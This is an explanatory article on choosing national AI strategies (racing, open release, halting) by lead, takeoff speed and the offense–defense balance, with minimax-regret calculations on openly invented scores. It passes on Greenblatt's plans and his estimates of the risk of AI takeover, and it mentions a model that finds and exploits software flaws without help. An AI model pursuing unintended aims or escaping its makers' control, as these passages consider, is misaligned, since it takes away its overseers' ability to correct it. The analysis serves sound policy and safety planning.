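# How AI strategies suited to one strategic regime backfire in another

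## The three conditions that decide which AI strategy fits

An AI strategy is a government's or company's plan for how fast to build advanced AI, whom to share it with and which limits to accept. Strategies include racing for the most capable system, publishing models openly, maintaining secrecy, negotiating rules and halting development. People who defend one of these usually make assumptions about how far ahead the leading developer is, how quickly AI improves, and whether AI makes attack or defense easier. If those assumptions are wrong, the strategy can do harm.

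Publishing an AI model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model can help a country under some conditions and hurt it under others. In "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) describe a future in which AI progress levels off, rivals easily copy every advance, and China competes hard to build the most capable systems. Secrecy achieves little in that future, and the United States may do better to publish or widely license safe versions of its key systems, so that other countries build on American technology before they build on Chinese. They also describe a future in which AI goes on to far outpace humans and copying is slow. There they want strong protection for model weights against theft and sabotage. A country that published its best weights under those conditions would give its rival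 a system the rival could not soon have built, and could not undo the release.

A strategic regime is a combination of three conditions: the size of the lead, the speed of takeoff and the balance between offense and defense. A strategy backfires in a regime if it leaves matters worse than carrying on as before would have. A strategy can fall short of the best available result, a shortfall known as regret, without backfiring.

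### Lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance

A lead is the number of months a rival would need to match the leader's present AI capability. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months, where people once assumed more than a year. Such estimates are rough because they depend on which models and tasks one compares, and on how easily a rival can copy. In Amanpour and Company's television interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan said that American laboratories complain of distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker system to imitate a stronger one. Once an American company releases a model, Chinese companies can test it and fairly soon follow with something close. A lead based on chips and experienced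 staff should therefore last longer than one based on a clever model, which may shrink soon after launch.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Feedback would drive a fast takeoff, as AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Takeoff might take months if this feedback is strong, but could take decades if experiments, chips or electricity hold it back.

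Beliefs about how AI will progress already drive defense policy. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts American opinion into three camps. Sprinters expect human-level AI soon, followed by self-reinforcing gains; marathoners expect uneven improvement across industries; skeptics compare AI to the dot-com bubble. A sprinter's strategy puts nearly everything into AI, even if that means scrapping a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If the breakthrough doesn't come, the United States will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and China may have cemented its industrial dominance. The skeptic's strategy is cheap, but if the skeptics are wrong, Washington must either accept Chinese technological domination or spend more to catch up than either of the other strategies would have cost. Webster preferred the marathoner's strategy mainly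 because a government can scale it up or down. He also judged in August 2025 that human-level AI was unlikely in the near term, and readers who doubt that have less reason to accept his ranking.

How much a lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose the leader stays three months ahead. If the takeoff lasts five years, the leader is a twentieth of the way through when the rival starts, and the two will look nearly equal throughout. If it lasts six months, the leader is halfway through when the rival starts. If it lasts two months, the leader finishes before the rival starts, while the rival's systems are still at about human level.

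The offense–defense balance is whether a given amount of AI capability helps attackers or defenders more. The most discussed example is in software security. Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, can reportedly find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws without human help, and Anthropic at first restricted who could use it. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning of our time* presents this as a glimpse of a world in which the balance tilts toward whoever exploits AI first. But whoever moves first may be a defender, such as a bank that uses the model to repair its own flaws before anyone exploits them. The more general reason to fear that AI favors attackers is that one group needs only one working tool to attack, whereas defense requires thousands of organizations to install the fix, usually voluntarily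 and at their own expense. The balance can also differ between fields, because a software company can ship a patch in days but a new vaccine takes far longer.

### The eight regimes

If each condition has two possible values, there are eight regimes. A lead counts as long here if the leader could use some months of it for safety work and still stay ahead. A responsible leader is a leading developer or state that would use its lead for safety work rather than to go faster. A decisive advantage is enough superiority to stop all rivals and keep them stopped without suffering ruinous retaliation.

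| Lead | Takeoff | Advantage | What tends to fit | What is most likely to backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Slow | Defense | Gradual rules; open release of most models | Racing, which alarms rivals for a small gain |
| Long | Slow | Offense | Restricted access while defenders prepare | Open release of the strongest models |
| Long | Fast | Defense | A responsible leader spending its lead on safety | A halt that binds only that leader |
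| Long | Fast | Offense | Tight security, with visible reassurance for rivals | Open release; secrecy so complete that rivals expect an attack |
| Short | Slow | Defense | Wide adoption, open release, ordinary regulation | Racing |
| Short | Slow | Offense | Stronger defenses; negotiated limits on the most dangerous systems | Open release |
| Short | Fast | Defense | A slowdown agreed and made checkable in advance | Rules that take years to write |
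| Short | Fast | Offense | A halt that every leading developer accepts and can verify | Racing; attacks on rival projects without a decisive advantage |

Nobody has observed most of these regimes, so the last two columns are deductions from the definitions. The eight regimes are not equally likely, because a fast takeoff gives defenders less time to adopt protective measures, which makes an advantage for offense more probable. A fast takeoff with a short lead and strong defense may be very unlikely.

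### Jervis and the two ways of misreading a rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the underlying idea to explain war and peace, long before anyone applied it to AI. His *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) compares two models of conflict. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor who doubts that others will resist. Concessions persuade him that they are weak, so he demands more, while firmness stops him. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

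In the spiral model, two states each want mainly to be safe, but fear drives them to arm. One arms as a precaution, the other sees a threat and arms in turn, and the first takes this as proof of hostility. Firmness makes things worse here, while reassurance might help. Europe before 1914 is the standard case. But reassurance tempts an aggressor, so the policy that suits each model does damage where the other model is true. Which model applies depends on the rival's intentions, which a government cannot observe directly, and the most visible evidence, that the rival is arming, fits both.

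In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Jervis shifted his focus from intentions to circumstances. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. He argued that its severity depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Combining these two conditions gives four possible worlds.

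- If offense has the advantage and postures look alike, even a state that wants only safety has reason to strike first. Jervis called this world doubly dangerous.
- If defense has the advantage but postures still look alike, the dilemma persists in a milder form, and states can often protect themselves without ruining one another's security.
- If offense has the advantage but postures are easy to tell apart, a peaceful state can buy visibly defensive arms and so escape the dilemma. Aggression remains possible, though the aggressor's purchases give some warning.
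- If defense has the advantage and postures are easy to tell apart, the world is doubly stable.

Governments choose strategies for the conditions they believe they face. The general staffs of 1914 believed attackers had the advantage, so they planned quick attacks, which ran into trenches and machine guns. France learned from that war to prepare for a defensive one, and lost to a German armored offensive in 1940.

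The debate on AI takes the offense–defense balance directly from Jervis. His other variable is whether offensive postures can be distinguished from defensive ones, and in AI they appear hard to tell apart. A data center that trains a model for drug discovery looks much like one that trains a model for cyberattack, and Sullivan told Amanpour and Company that counting missiles and warheads is much easier than determining AI capability. If postures are that hard to read, AI rivals are in one of the first two of Jervis's four worlds, and the offense–defense balance decides which. Lead and takeoff speed have no counterpart in those four worlds.

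### Who has matched AI strategies to conditions

Sullivan and Feldman come closest to mapping all the strategic regimes. They first ask whether AI progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or stays "bounded and jagged", meaning it reaches limits for a while and remains strong in some tasks and weak in others. The other two questions are whether catching up with a breakthrough is hard or easy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or prefers to adopt and imitate. Two answers to each question give eight worlds, and they sketch an American policy for each.

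| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Suggested American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a national crash program; guard weights; seek mutual restraint with Beijing |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, pace development so that safety keeps up, give allies selective access |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; strengthen cyber, biological and infrastructure defenses |
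| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build safeguards; invest in robotics |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Long-term industrial policy; early adoption at home and abroad |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety, accountability and broad prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems quickly, perhaps through open release |
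| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment; compete on deployment |

The value of export controls on advanced chips depends on the world. In World One, Washington would tighten them as far as it could enforce them. In World Seven, they bring less benefit and in extreme cases may undermine the effort to spread American systems. In World Three, their value depends on why catching up is easy. If China has built its own line of chips, controls on American ones are essentially useless, but if it relies on distillation or theft, they still give the United States more time. Sullivan and Feldman advise a government to choose the world it thinks most likely, test each policy there, and then protect itself in the worlds where the stakes are highest, even improbable ones. They attach no probabilities or payoffs to the worlds, so two officials could follow the method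 and choose different policies.

Sullivan and Feldman's axes overlap only partly with lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance. Ease of catching up is how fast a gap closes, while lead is the size of the gap in months. Whether AI reaches superintelligence is separate from takeoff speed, because it could get there slowly. Whether China is racing concerns a rival's behavior, which is closer to Jervis's 1976 work than to any of the three conditions. The largest difference is that no axis covers the offense–defense balance, which matters for the case of open release. World Seven therefore includes two regimes, one where offense has the advantage and one where defense does. Bounded AI could still help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and Sullivan and Feldman name such misuse as the main risk in World Five. Their advice to release "safe versions" works if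 developers can make a released model safe and keep it safe after strangers have modified it. The advice depends mostly on that condition where offense has the advantage.

Another scheme, from 2024, ranks three broad plans and does not include national rivalry as an axis. Under cooperative development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers an edge, which they use to deploy protective AI widely. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an allied coalition takes control of AI laboratories and races to a dominant position. A global moratorium stops frontier development above some level of capability. The ranking depends on how hard alignment is (making powerful AI systems reliably do what people intend) and on timelines (the years until AI can fully replace a human remote worker).

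| Timeline | Alignment easy | Alignment moderately hard | Alignment very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

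Cooperation needs time, because on short timelines the temptation to race or break an agreement is too strong. Racing early on a long timeline speeds up AI development and hardens rivalries without bringing dominance any sooner. If alignment is very hard, the winner of a race gets a system it cannot control, so it hardly matters who wins. On timelines of about three years or less, a moratorium becomes more attractive even if alignment is easy, because there is no time to adapt to misuse and social disruption. This all assumes that each strategy is feasible and that the reader has no initial preference among them. In practice, a moratorium is probably the hardest of the three to achieve.

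Timelines are about when powerful AI arrives, and takeoff speed is how fast it improves afterwards. The two tend to go together, since a long wait from today's level suggests gradual progress, but AI could arrive late and then improve quickly. Alignment difficulty is more loosely linked to the offense–defense balance, because attackers gain if it is hard to build AI that defenders can trust. Alignment difficulty also limits what the three conditions can settle, since a responsible actor's long lead helps little if no amount of safety work would make the resulting system controllable.

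Some authors count the conditions each plan depends on instead of ranking the plans. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, sets out four scenarios and what each needs to succeed. According to the forum post *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Barnett and Scher prefer the "Off Switch and Halt" scenario because it depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. But the count is a crude guide, since a plan with one very unlikely condition can be worse than a plan with four likely ones.

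In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers how much time different levels of political will would allow for work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years, with a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then hands further work to AI systems under arrangements that may be makeshift. Plan D has only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and little support from leadership. In Plan E, there is almost no effort, and the useful work is to raise political will. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI takes over run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under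 Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and their order matters more than the exact figures. Although Plan A carries the least risk, he would direct most effort to Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders have the most influence.

Lead means nearly the same thing here as in the eight regimes, except that someone must also be willing to spend it. A six-month lead held by a company that uses it to go faster belongs under Plan E, however comfortable the lead looks from outside. In Plan A, governments bring about a slow takeoff by cooperating, whereas a planner using the eight regimes starts by treating takeoff speed as given. The offense–defense balance is again not one of the axes.

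## How to measure the cost of choosing for the wrong conditions

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to ask which policies work in several worlds, which ones a government could reverse, and which would do damage if the government planned for the wrong world. To answer the last question, officials need a measure of damage. Almost every strategy fits some regimes and fails in others, so that alone is not a reason to accept or reject one.

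The usual measure is regret, the part of a bad outcome that a better choice would have avoided. If a regime is so dangerous that every strategy ends badly, choosing any of them carries little regret.

The calculation has four steps.

1. List the strategies, including carrying on as before. Describe each one closely enough that two people would be scoring the same thing. "A halt" is too vague, because a halt that binds one company does far less than a halt that binds every leading developer.
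2. List the regimes that might hold.
3. Score every strategy in every regime, using one scale throughout.
4. In each regime, subtract each strategy's score from the best score in that regime.

As a formula:

Regret(s, r) = max score(s′, r) − score(s, r)

Here s is the chosen strategy, r is the regime, and the maximum runs over every strategy s′ on the list. Regret is never negative, and it is zero for the strategy that does best in that regime.

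The statistician Leonard Savage put forward this approach in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Abraham Wald had earlier proposed choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and Savage applied the same idea to shortfalls from the best available outcome. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage calls this shortfall "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional and wrongly suggested that people always find out how much they lost by their mistake. For example, a government that races may never learn what a halt would have achieved.

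### A worked example

The scores below are invented percent chances of avoiding catastrophe. Savage notes that if a venture can only succeed or fail, one can value success at 1 and failure at 0, so a strategy's value is its chance of success. On this scale, a future in which one government dominates everyone else counts the same as a future of shared prosperity, provided both avoid catastrophe. Someone who cares about that difference needs another scale.

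There are three regimes:

- R1 is a long lead held by a responsible leader, with a fast takeoff and attack favored.
- R2 is a short lead, with a slow takeoff and defense favored.
- R3 is a short lead, with a fast takeoff and attack favored.

In R1, racing keeps a responsible leader far enough ahead to spend months on safety, and open release eliminates that lead. In R2, defenders benefit from wide access to models, and racing gains little. In R3, nobody has time to spare, so a halt helps most. The table shows each score, with the regret in brackets.

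| Strategy | R1 | R2 | R3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70 (0) | 60 (25) | 25 (20) | 25 |
| Open release | 20 (50) | 85 (0) | 10 (35) | 50 |
| Halt | 50 (20) | 65 (20) | 45 (0) | 20 |
| Carry on | 40 (30) | 70 (15) | 20 (25) | 30 |

The best score in R1 is 70, for racing. Halting scores 50 there, so its regret is 70 − 50 = 20. The best scores in R2 and R3 are 85 and 45. Minimax regret, which planners call "least worst regret", means choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is halting.

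Halting's largest regret is only five points lower than racing's, and that lead depends on halting's score in R1. If that score falls from 50 to 40, halting's largest regret rises to 30 and racing wins with 25. The two strategies tie if the score is 45.

Halting's score in R3 matters much less, although R3 is the only regime where halting is best. If that score fell from 45 to 5, halting would be the worst of the four strategies in R3 but would still have the smallest maximum regret. Racing would then be best in R3 with 25, so halting's regret there would be 20, no higher than its regret in R1 and R2. Two people who use minimax regret with these scores should therefore argue about how much a halt would waste a responsible leader's advantage in R1, rather than whether a halt in R3 offers a 45% or a 25% chance, which wouldn't change their choice.

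### Regret without backfire

Regret is the gap between a strategy's score and the score of the best one available. Backfire is measured against carrying on instead, by subtracting the score for carrying on from each of the other scores.

| Strategy | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +30 | −10 | +5 |
| Open release | −20 | +15 | −10 |
| Halt | +10 | −5 | +25 |

A negative number means the strategy backfires, giving a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe than carrying on would. Halting in R1 gives a 50% chance where racing would have given 70%, so its regret is 20 percentage points, but it does not backfire because carrying on would have given only 40%. Racing in R2 does backfire, because it gives 60% where carrying on would have given 70%.

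The size of the regret does not indicate whether a strategy has backfired. Halting has a regret of 20 in both R1 and R2, but it backfires only in R2.

By definition, carrying on cannot backfire, so a government that tried only to avoid backfire would never change anything, and in R1 it would forgo 30 points. If the leading companies are already racing, carrying on includes a good deal of racing, and a government that announces a race changes less than it appears to.

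### How probable a regime has to be

Suppose R3 is ruled out and the choice is between racing and open release. Let p be the probability of R2, so that R1 has probability 1 − p. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then:

- Racing: 70(1 − p) + 60p = 70 − 10p
- Open release: 20(1 − p) + 85p = 20 + 65p

Open release does better if 20 + 65p is greater than 70 − 10p, which happens when p is greater than two-thirds. At the break-even probability of two-thirds, both strategies give about 63%.

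Comparing the regrets is a faster way to reach the same answer. Open release has a regret of 50 points if R1 holds, and racing has a regret of 25 if R2 holds. The break-even probability of R2 is 50 ÷ (50 + 25), again two-thirds. Wrongly choosing open release loses twice as many points as wrongly choosing racing, so a person should choose open release only if R2 is more than twice as probable as R1.

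A break-even figure also shows whether a disagreement affects the decision. If one official puts the probability of R2 at 20% and another at 50%, both should prefer racing to open release, despite the wide gap between their estimates. Estimates of 60% and 70% are closer, but the break-even figure lies between them, so the two officials should choose differently.

The same method works with all three regimes. Racing beats halting by 20 points in R1, but loses by 5 in R2 and by 20 in R3, so racing is better only if the probability of R1 exceeds the probability of R3 plus a quarter of the probability of R2. At 40% for R1, 40% for R2 and 20% for R3, racing gives 57% and halting 55%. If R1 falls to 30% and R3 rises to 30%, racing gives 52.5% and halting 54.5%.

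### Minimax regret or expected value

Those last calculations found each strategy's expected value by multiplying its score in each regime by the probability of that regime and adding the results. Because the scores are percent chances of avoiding catastrophe, the total is the strategy's overall chance of avoiding it. The best strategy depends on how likely a person thinks each regime is.

| Probability of R1, R2, R3 | Race | Open release | Halt | Carry on |
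|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 51.7 | 38.3 | **53.3** | 43.3 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | **56.3** | 33.8 | 52.5 | 42.5 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 57.5 | **71.0** | 61.5 | 62.0 |

Minimax regret leads to halting in all three rows because it ignores probabilities. Someone with the beliefs in the last row who follows it anyway gives up 9.5 percentage points of their own estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe. Minimax regret also ranks carrying on above open release, although no set of probabilities makes carrying on the best of the four options.

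The two methods differ in how they treat probabilities, and regret itself does not cause the difference. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that minimizing expected regret always leads to the same choice as minimizing expected cost. The lowest possible cost in each regime is fixed, so subtracting it changes every strategy's expected cost by the same amount.

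The main argument for minimax regret is that there may be no good way to set the probabilities. Anderson and Zachary give the example of home heating in Britain, which might move to hydrogen or electric heat pumps depending on politics, technology and public attitudes. A fixed procedure also protects a public body from the suspicion that it picked probabilities to suit a favored company. Both points apply to AI, where estimates of takeoff speed vary widely and many forecasters work for companies with a stake in the answer.

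Minimax regret also improves on Wald's rule, which chooses the strategy with the least bad worst outcome. In the example, every strategy has its lowest score in R3, so Wald's rule would ignore R1 and R2. Savage illustrates the problem with a person who owns a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1 unit, while using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if the owner falls. Under Wald's rule, the owner throws the old ladder away whatever a test shows, because only the worst case counts and no test can reduce the worst-case loss below the cost of a new ladder. Under minimax regret, a reliable enough test can change the choice. This matters for AI strategy because governments will keep learning about the regime they are in.

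Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under Wald's rule and slightly lower, 0.329, under minimax regret.

### Objections to minimax regret

A method that ignores probabilities treats an absurd regime the same as a likely one. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that American cars would have stopped using internal combustion engines by 1970. Almost anyone would have bet against it, but minimax regret leads to choosing a side by coin toss, because a wrong choice brings the same regret either way. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) calls the evidence for using least worst regret weak, and objects to what looks like a deliberate attempt to avoid assigning probabilities to scenarios.

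In practice, analysts who don't assign probabilities use similar judgment to choose the scenarios. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studied how Britain decides how much electricity generating capacity to secure for a future winter. He proved that when the choice is a single quantity and the cost curves are convex (they bend upward), two extreme scenarios determine the answer. The others have no effect unless they become more extreme than those two. The 2015 report by National Grid, which ran the electricity system, used 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20. Anderson and Zachary found that two of them alone gave the same answer as all 19, 47.8 gigawatts. In AI strategy, a person can change the recommendation by adding one extreme regime to the list, without claiming that the regime is likely.

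Another objection, which the statistician Herman Chernoff raised and Savage discusses at length, is that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose a fifth strategy, sabotaging rival projects, scores 80 in R1, 20 in R2 and 5 in R3. The best score in R1 rises from 70 to 80, which adds ten points to every other strategy's regret there.

| Strategy | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
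|---|---|---|
| Race | 25 | 25 |
| Open release | 50 | 60 |
| Halt | 20 | 30 |
| Carry on | 30 | 40 |
| Sabotage | – | 65 |

Sabotage has the largest regret, so nobody using minimax regret would choose it. But including it as an option changes the choice from halting to racing, even though neither strategy's scores change. Including it raises halting's largest regret but not racing's, which occurs in R2, where sabotage does not change the best score. This switch cannot happen under expected value, because the totals for racing and halting do not depend on the other options.

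Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. He replied that nobody claims minimax regret finds the best act, and defended it as a rule of thumb and a way for a group to compromise. It is not strange if a banquet committee about to agree on chicken settles on duck after learning that goose is available.

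The same reading works for AI. Suppose three advisers are each certain of a different regime. Halting is the only strategy that none of them thinks will lose more than 20 points. But Savage admitted that such a compromise is undemocratic, because it doesn't depend on how many people hold each opinion. Halting would still be the compromise if ten of twelve advisers were sure of R2.

People can exploit the flaw Chernoff objected to. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly best in one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed dummy option. A percent scale limits this trick because no score can exceed 100. In the example, open release cannot win this way, since the dummy would have to score above 120 in R2. Racing can win if the dummy scores above 75 in R1, and an enthusiast could easily claim such a score.

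As a partial remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option in each scenario, which one extreme score affects less. In the example, halting wins on that measure both before and after sabotage joins the list. The backfire table is safer still, because it compares every option with carrying on, and adding options doesn't change that comparison. But no version of regret removes the problem entirely without bringing probabilities back in. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any continuous rule based on ordinary regrets that is immune to Chernoff's objection must be equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

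Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rational decision rule should have and reports that none of the commonly used rules has all eight.

Savage thought minimax regret was tolerable if the largest regret it allows is quite small compared with what the serious alternatives put at risk. Here it isn't small, because halting risks 20 points and racing risks 25. By 1971, when he wrote the preface to the second edition, Savage had lost faith in minimax rules altogether and listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

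For AI strategy, expected value is the better basis for a choice, and it does not require exact probabilities. Anderson and Zachary propose a middle course in which planners judge only whether one scenario is more probable than another. Such a judgment can be enough in the example, where anyone who thinks R3 is at least as probable as R1 should prefer halting to racing, whatever they think of R2. The largest regret is still worth calculating as a warning. Open release has a largest regret of 50, so its supporters need good reason to rule out the regime in which that regret occurs.

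### How much invented scores can show

The example is no evidence that a real government should halt, because changes of five points can reverse the result, and nobody can estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe to within five points. If every score for halting falls by five and every score for racing rises by five, halting's largest regret becomes 30 and racing's becomes 20.

The break-even probability is no more reliable. It depends on the four scores for racing and open release in R1 and R2. If each score could be wrong by ten points in either direction, the break-even probability of R2 could be anywhere from 40% to 93%. Provided R3 is ruled out, an official who thinks R2 is 95% likely can still prefer open release to racing with some confidence, but one who thinks it is 70% likely cannot.

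Invented scores can show what a person's opinions commit them to. Someone who wants to race in every regime has to claim that racing is at least as good as open release in R2, and explain what racing would gain when takeoff is slow and defense is strong. Someone who favors open release has to say how probable R1 is, or why publishing the best weights would do less harm there than the table's scores imply. Two people who score the strategies separately can also find the few scores that account for their disagreement. It helps to write the scores down before calculating any regrets, because it is easy to adjust a score after seeing which strategy it favors.

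The method also treats the regime as fixed. Anderson and Zachary assume a single decision that has no effect on which scenario occurs. But an AI strategy can change the regime it is used in. If racing in R2 speeds up progress enough to bring about R3, the score of 60 for racing in R2 is too high.

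## Racing for a lead when progress is slow and defense is strong

Racing means putting speed ahead of other aims to reach some level of AI capability before a rival. Few of its supporters call it safe, but they argue that coming second would be worse. This is a serious argument if takeoff is fast and attackers have the advantage.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI software improves. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, cites earlier work on automated research in which better software currently doubles what a given number of chips can do about every six months. At that pace, a three-month lead makes the leader's chips about 1.4 times as effective as the same number of a rival's chips. If AI systems take over the research, the doubling time might fall to one or two months, and the same lead would give an advantage of roughly three to eight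 times. The leader might then be able to disable the rival's defenses, including its nuclear deterrent, before the rival has anything comparable.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over states without it (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. If a small lead does become lasting power, a government could reasonably accept some risk of disaster to keep that power from an adversary.

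### Why the prize disappears

Now suppose takeoff lasts fifteen years and the doubling time stays near six months. The leader's three-month lead still amounts to a factor of 1.4, which a rival can make up by using 40% more chips. The rival also has years to hire experienced staff, imitate released models or steal research.

In a gradual race, the losing side also learns it is behind long before anyone has a decisive advantage, and can spy on the leader or interfere with its project, as Katzke and Futerman point out. They add that gradual gains tend to spread across borders, so the leader probably never gets far enough ahead to dominate.

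Strong defense protects the rival even if the technical gap is wide. To control a nuclear power, the leader would have to stop it from retaliating, which means finding its submarines and mobile missiles and getting into its command networks. If AI helps the rival hide and repair these at least as much as it helps the leader find and break them, the leader cannot dictate terms despite its better technology.

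Racing still does harm, because the harm comes from what governments do when they believe a lead is valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists several ways a race harms safety work: it shortens the time available for alignment research, diverts money and staff from it, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. In an illustrative model from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), takeoff takes 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule.

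Racing also puts money in the wrong place. When a technology spreads gradually, a country gains mostly by using it widely in its factories, hospitals and armed forces, and it can stay competitive without owning the most advanced version. A crash program to reach the frontier takes engineers, electricity and chips away from that work and from the defenses that make this regime safe. Webster saw a similar risk in the sprinter's strategy, which could leave China dominant in industry.

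Racing also alarms rivals, who may start racing themselves. This is why, for a regime with a short lead, slow takeoff and strong defense, the earlier worked example gave racing a lower score than carrying on.

### When an economic lead lasts

Companies and countries sometimes keep an early lead for decades, so the claim that rivals catch up when progress is slow needs testing. Sytsma built a model to find out when an early lead lasts. It has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, breadth of AI deployment, hardware and income. He says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening these gaps until the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policy.

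In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. With Q for the gap in quality and D for the gap in deployment, once the initial head start is over the model reduces to two equations:

Change in Q per year = aQ + βD

Change in D per year = ρQ + bD

The number a describes how a lead in quality affects itself. If a is negative, knowledge leaks to the follower and the lead shrinks, halving about every five years at a = −0.14. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's own research and the lead grows, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The number b describes how a lead in deployment affects itself, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. The other two numbers describe how experience from deployment improves quality (β) and how better quality leads to wider deployment (ρ).

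The two blocs return to parity if the forces that erode a lead outweigh the loop between quality and deployment, which means that a + b is below zero and ab is greater than βρ. Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario sets a and b at −0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. This makes ab 0.0625 and βρ 0.005, so the lead disappears. In his "development flywheel" scenario, a and b are −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. This makes ab 0.04 and βρ 0.81, so the gap grows even though the leader's technology leaks quickly.

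So slow progress does not guarantee that rivals converge. A leader can also pull away when hardware is scarce if it spends its extra income on chips and data centers, uses them to deploy more AI, and earns still more. But in both cases, the advantage comes from deployment and investment, which a country can pursue without racing to the frontier.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, varying these and other parameters and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The shares below are for the runs in which investment adjusts quickly.

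| Head start | Return to parity | Gap grows, but stays under 100-fold | 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes extreme dominance more common but hardly changes how often the blocs converge. A government therefore cannot turn a fading lead into a growing one by starting further ahead, and racing for extra months when leads fade brings only a temporary benefit. Extra months are worth having where leads grow, but in the runs where the gap grew and stayed under 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

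Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive value of a. This strongly supports the view that extreme dominance depends on AI speeding up its own development, but it isn't evidence that such dominance is likely. Sytsma drew values of a uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a self-reinforcing lead from the start. If a is probably negative, convergence should be far more common than his table suggests.

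He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength package of restrictions on the leader's computing power and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% of the cases with one. When progress is slow, the follower therefore has time to respond, and the leader has to keep defending its lead.

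Sytsma models income, and he says that a decisive economic advantage need not let the leader coerce anyone. He leaves out alignment failures, misuse and loss of control, so his results cannot show whether a lead would be worth the risks of racing for it.

### How a race cuts into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models those risks directly. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which is powerful enough to end the race. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down.

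The winner's AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

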